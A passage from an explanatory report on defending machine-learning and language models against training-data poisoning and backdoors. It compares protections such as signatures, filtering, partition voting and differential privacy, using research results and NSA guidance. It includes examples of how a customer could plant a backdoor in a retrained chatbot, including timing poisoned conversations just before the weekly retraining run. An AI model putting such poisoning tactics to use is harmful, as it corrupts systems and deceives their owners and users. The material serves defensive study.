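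In the second kind, one attacker passes on what they have learned from the finished model. An attacker who tries thousands of inputs to find one that misleads the model usually discards the rest, but could sell them, along with the model's answers, to someone who wants to copy the model. Duddu and colleagues also tested the value of reconstructed training records by having one attacker recover celebrity photographs from a model's training data and give them to another, who wanted to know the proportion of men and women in that data. In one comparison, the second attacker's accuracy rose from 63% to 88% when recovered photographs replaced three-quarters of their own.

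To predict whether two attacks will work well together, Duddu and colleagues look for something that the first attack changes and the second depends on. For example, poisoning can make a model memorise unusual records, which helps an attacker find out whether a record was in the training data. By the same reasoning, they predict that poisoning hinders copying the model, because a copy learns unusual records badly.

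Their experiment supported this prediction. On CIFAR-100, a copy trained on 25,000 of the original model's answers matched the original on 67% of test images when the original was clean, but on only 40% when 5% of the original's training data was poisoned. However, the poisoning also cut the original's accuracy from 62% to 34%. A backdoor that left accuracy intact might hinder copying much less.

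Duddu and colleagues point out that an attacker with full access to a model gains nothing from a partner who can copy it. Similarly, the tenant who wants to know the original weights can download them and has no reason to approach the publisher.

Duddu and colleagues call their method a heuristic. It relies on correlations in earlier research, and they tested it on only five new combinations. It also leaves out attacks that use timing and other side channels, hardware faults or the order of training data, so it doesn't cover most of what the tenant can do. The chatbot's defender would have to work out separately how the tenant might work with others. For example, a tenant who noticed that retraining always started at two on Sunday morning could tell a customer how late to submit poisoned conversations, leaving the contractors less time to check them.

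## Which protections remove which capability

A customer could plant a backdoor in the chatbot through its retraining set, so the company could secure that dataset better. It could encrypt the dataset, let only its collection software write to it, and have that software attach a digital signature to each record. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and anyone can use it to check that a record hasn't changed since the key holder signed it.

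A customer submits a poisoned conversation. The collection software has permission to write, so it signs the conversation, encrypts it and stores it. On Sunday the retraining software decrypts the conversation and finds the signature valid. The protections have all worked as intended, because they stop people from reading or changing records without permission, and the customer has done neither.

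The table shows how common protections affect five capabilities. The last column covers the influence an attacker gains by adding records. A dash means no effect.

| Protection | Inspect | Indirectly inspect | Change records | Contribute | Influence the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypting stored data | Removes | – | Limits | – | – |
| Access control | Removes | – | Removes | – | – |
| Hashes and signatures | – | – | Detects | – | – |
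| Random or delayed snapshots | – | – | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Read-only access in training | – | – | Removes, for training software | – | – |
| Filtering | – | – | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Accepting data only from chosen sources | – | – | – | Removes, for everyone else | Removes, for everyone else |
| Partition voting | – | – | – | – | Bounds |
| Differential privacy | – | Limits | – | – | Bounds |

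Choosing data sources is the only protection that removes an attacker's ability to contribute training data, but it also sacrifices useful data. The chatbot's owner would have to stop retraining on customers' conversations, and the developer of a general language model would have to give up most of the web. Partition voting and differential privacy let the poisoned record in but limit its effect on the model.

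### Hashes, snapshots and signatures

The hashes that some publishers now attach to listed images work well against an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and replaces the images there, as long as people who download the images discard any that don't match. The check misses images that were already poisoned when the publisher computed their hashes, and it rejects harmless images that their owners have since resized.

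A developer can't compare a web crawl with an earlier version, because the crawler's copy is the first one they see. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA and five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, suggests looking for agreement between sources instead. For example, a developer could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. That would stop an outsider who controls one web page, but it would be less effective against the automated commenters in Graf and colleagues' study, which could post the same text on thousands of sites.

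The guidance recommends that Wikipedia and similar sites defend against timed edits by copying their articles in a random order, or by freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them before releasing a copy. An editor who can't predict when the software will reach an article has to keep a bad edit in place for longer, which gives volunteers more time to remove it. Neither measure helps if the edit looks reasonable to the volunteers.

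A signature on a downloaded model shows that the file is the one its publisher released, so checking it reveals whether an intruder has swapped the file on the download server. But if the publisher unknowingly trained on a web page that an outsider poisoned to plant a backdoor, the signed model will contain that backdoor. NSA advises companies to ask publishers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, which is about all an honest publisher can promise. Checking the signature when the model loads also can't detect a bit that another tenant flips in memory afterwards.

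Provenance records, which log where each piece of data came from and what happened to it, are more useful against contributors, but only after an attack. If the company discovers that a customer planted a backdoor, it can find that customer's other conversations, remove them and retrain from an earlier version of the model. The guidance recommends keeping these records in a signed log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, which would also help the company notice deleted records.

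Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend a simpler precaution inside the pipeline: denying training software permission to write to the dataset, which it normally needs only to read. An intruder in that software can then alter the data during one training run but can't damage the stored records that later runs will use. The same applies to the software that validates a dataset.

### Filtering

A filter can reject a record because of its contents, even if it arrived by the normal route. NSA recommends software that looks for statistically unusual records and removes them before training. Such software might well catch the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used, since long runs of random tokens are rare in ordinary text.

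It is less likely to catch a clean-label image or a polite support conversation whose trigger is an ordinary phrase. Graf and colleagues' simulation showed that filters that score whole web pages are also poor at finding planted comments.

Even a good filter may only make poisoning take more effort. If it removes nine in ten poisoned records, an attacker can submit ten times as many to get the same number through. The guidance describes filtering web-scale data as "a best-effort endeavor" for which prescribing exact methods is impractical for now.

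### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poisoned records by confining each one to a single model's training data. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and classifies each input by a vote among the models.

Suppose a company trains 240 models, and 150 of them classify a message as spam while 90 classify it as legitimate. At worst, a poisoned record makes one model switch from spam to legitimate, which narrows the gap by two votes. The decision therefore withstands

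*(150 − 90) / 2 = 30 poisoned records*

or 29 if the system resolves ties in favour of "legitimate". This holds however cleverly the attacker designs the records, and even if the attacker knows the whole dataset.

The guarantee holds only if adding a record does not change which models the other records are assigned to. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each record to a model by a fixed calculation on its contents, which for images is the sum of the pixel values. They also sort each model's records before training and fix the random seed, so that the same records always produce the same model.

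An attacker who alters an existing record may affect two models, because the change can move the record from one model's training data to another's. The 150-to-90 vote therefore withstands 30 added records but only 15 altered ones. If the attacker can change only labels, Levine and Feizi limit the effect of each change to one model by ignoring labels when they assign records to models.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), if the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data. The company doesn't need to know the trigger or have a clean dataset. If its existing models vote 150 to 90 on a message, it knows that removing any 29 training records would not change the result.

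The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. The table gives results from Levine and Feizi. The fourth column shows how many added or deleted records the system can withstand while still guaranteeing the right answer for half of the test images. The training times assume that one GPU trains all the models in turn.

| Training data | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Records withstood | Training time |
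|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 pictures | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 pictures | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 pictures | 1,000 | 44.52% | None | 5 hours |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 2.2 hours |

A model can learn to recognize digits from 20 to 50 examples, so a vote among thousands of models can be reasonably accurate. With 1,000 models for CIFAR-10, each one trains on about 50 pictures and is right only 23% of the time on its own. Even the best CIFAR-10 result is well below the 91% that an ordinary classifier reached in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments. Nine records is also fewer than the 25 that Zeng and colleagues used for their backdoor.

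In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend voting to language models, which write an answer one token at a time. This is difficult because changing an early token affects all the later ones, and because many changes don't matter, such as starting an answer with "To" instead of "You". They therefore calculate separately how many records an attacker needs in order to change an answer in any way and how many to produce a particular harmful answer.

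Forcing an agent to take a particular action can require many more poisoned records than just changing its action. Suppose each poisoned record can change one model's vote, and 150 of 240 models vote for the agent to look up an account, 90 vote for it to ask the user a question, and none vote for it to transfer money. About 30 poisoned records could make the agent ask a question. Making it transfer money takes about 80, because the attacker has to take votes from both of the other options until all three have 80.

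In their experiments, Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's choice of tools against an attacker who modified up to 0.5% of the dataset. Voting also cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. But the system must run every model for each answer, and Ghitu and Wicker consider the resulting delay an unsolved problem. Fine-tuning only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

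Their work concerns data that developers use after general training, so it does not protect against a backdoor that the original model learned from the web. Extending voting to that earlier stage would be difficult. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents takes at least 500 models, even if all the models would otherwise agree. If a developer split the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model among 500 models, each would get 520 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the original.

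### Differential privacy

Differential privacy lets a developer train one model on all the data. In the usual method, the training software limits the size of each record's gradient, sums the gradients in a batch, and adds random noise to the total. Nobody can then tell with confidence from the finished model whether a particular record was in the data. One record can't change the model much, so an attacker who adds only a few records can't either.

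Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, work out how far this protects against poisoning. A setting called ε (epsilon) determines how much one record can matter, with smaller values giving more protection. In the pure form of differential privacy, adding *k* records can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most

*e^(kε)*

An outcome can be anything about the finished model, such as whether it obeys a certain trigger. With 250 added records and an ε of 0.01, the poison can multiply an outcome's probability by at most *e*^2.5, or about 12. A one-in-a-million chance could rise to about 12 in a million, and a 5% chance could rise to 61%, so the guarantee is much more useful against rare behaviour than against behaviour that was already fairly likely.

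Most practical systems use a weaker form with a second setting, δ (delta), which allows a small extra probability on top of the factor. This allowance also grows with the number of records. According to a formula in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), it becomes

*δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)*

which in this example is about 1,100 times δ. Ma and colleagues note that under the pure form, an attacker can never be certain of complete success, but under the weaker form this may be possible with enough records.

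Google has used the weaker form for all of the general training of a language model with 1 billion parameters. The model was the largest of its kind with openly available weights when *VaultGemma* (2025) came out. Its ε is 2, and the guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens. For three added sequences, the guarantee allows a probability to rise by a factor of *e*^6, or about 400, so a 1% chance could become a certainty. For 250 sequences, the factor has 218 digits. The guarantee therefore puts no useful limit on an attack like Souly and colleagues', which scattered 250 documents through the training data.

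VaultGemma may resist poisoning better than its differential privacy guarantee suggests. Ma and colleagues attacked two simpler differentially private systems and did less damage than the theory allows, although their attacks worked once they could poison enough records. VaultGemma's developers tested it for memorized text and detected none, which is good evidence of protection against indirect inspection, but they didn't test for backdoors.

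Differential privacy also makes a model less accurate. VaultGemma, which was trained with it, answered 52% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 71% for Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without it. On trivia questions the scores were 11% and 40%. VaultGemma's developers say it is about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), the average factuality score for text about AI was 43.2% for VaultGemma and 51.9% for Gemma 3. Some of these differences may come from Gemma 3's newer design and training methods rather than from differential privacy.

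Differentially private training also takes longer. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) reports that each pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training. *FlashDP* (2025) attributes the difficulty of using private training on large models mainly to the time and memory needed to process each record's gradient separately. Private training also works poorly with small batches, so Google trained VaultGemma on 2,048 chips with about 518,000 sequences in each batch.

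A defender who specifies exactly what the attacker can do may get a stronger guarantee. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calculates guarantees for image classifiers by considering each combination of additions and removals separately. For 100 changes, for example, it checks 100 additions and no removals, 99 additions and one removal, and so on, then uses the weakest result. If the attacker is an outsider who can only contribute data, a defender could skip every combination that includes a removal, and the guarantee would be at least as strong and possibly stronger. But the method requires training many models to estimate how often each answer occurs, and the paper tests it only on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

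### Calculating the worst case exactly

Guarantees like these are cautious, so a system may withstand more poisoning than they cover. Sosnin and colleagues try to find the exact limit by writing all of training as one mathematical problem. Its equations describe the changes the attacker may make, every adjustment to the weights, and the finished model's performance on test data. Mixed-integer programming then searches for the most damaging attack and proves that no worse one exists.

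So far, this works only for very small models. The researchers trained a single linear layer, which calculates a weighted sum of a record's features, on 80 to 320 records. On an artificial dataset of 100 records, with a time limit of one hour, the software proved the worst case for up to five changed labels. For six or more, it gave only an upper limit on the damage.

The result also applies to a single random seed, and the method doesn't cover an attacker who only adds records.

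*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) reaches larger datasets by considering only changed labels and idealised networks of infinite width. It combines voting with a calculation of how many bad labels each model can withstand, whereas Levine and Feizi had to assume that one bad label could completely change a model's vote. On CIFAR-10, ten models with this calculation could withstand up to 26.5% more changed labels than 1,000 models without it. This would help against the chatbot's labelling contractors but not against its customers, because they write new records.

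### Official guidance

NSA and its partners published their guidance in May 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others. The guidance lists ten general practices, including encryption, access control, signatures, provenance tracking, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. It then covers three risks in more detail: data from outside suppliers, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the data a system receives gradually diverges from its training data.

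It doesn't treat adding data as a separate capability. The definition of data security it adopts covers unauthorised discovery, access, use, modification and destruction. That list includes use, which the Intel scheme has no term for, but omits addition. The section on maliciously modified data includes the deliberate insertion of inaccurate or misleading information, a description that fits an invented news story better than a poisoned page whose individual sentences are all true.

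The paper's practical advice is better than its categories suggest. It acknowledges that hashes can't protect a web crawl, and advises organisations that can't check such data properly not to use it until a better system of trust exists. It also advises companies to protect user feedback to the same standard as other training data, and to retest a model whenever they add feedback. For the chatbot, that would mean testing every Sunday, although an ordinary test would miss a backdoor unless it included the trigger.

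The recommendation to add more clean data, so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them, could mislead a defender who is worried about backdoors. Adding clean data may reduce general damage, but it made little difference to the simple backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested.

According to the guidance, a gradual change in a model's performance probably indicates data drift, while a sudden and dramatic one is more likely to be an attack. A customer who plants a backdoor over several weeks of retraining may cause neither kind of change, because the backdoor doesn't affect the model's answers to ordinary inputs.
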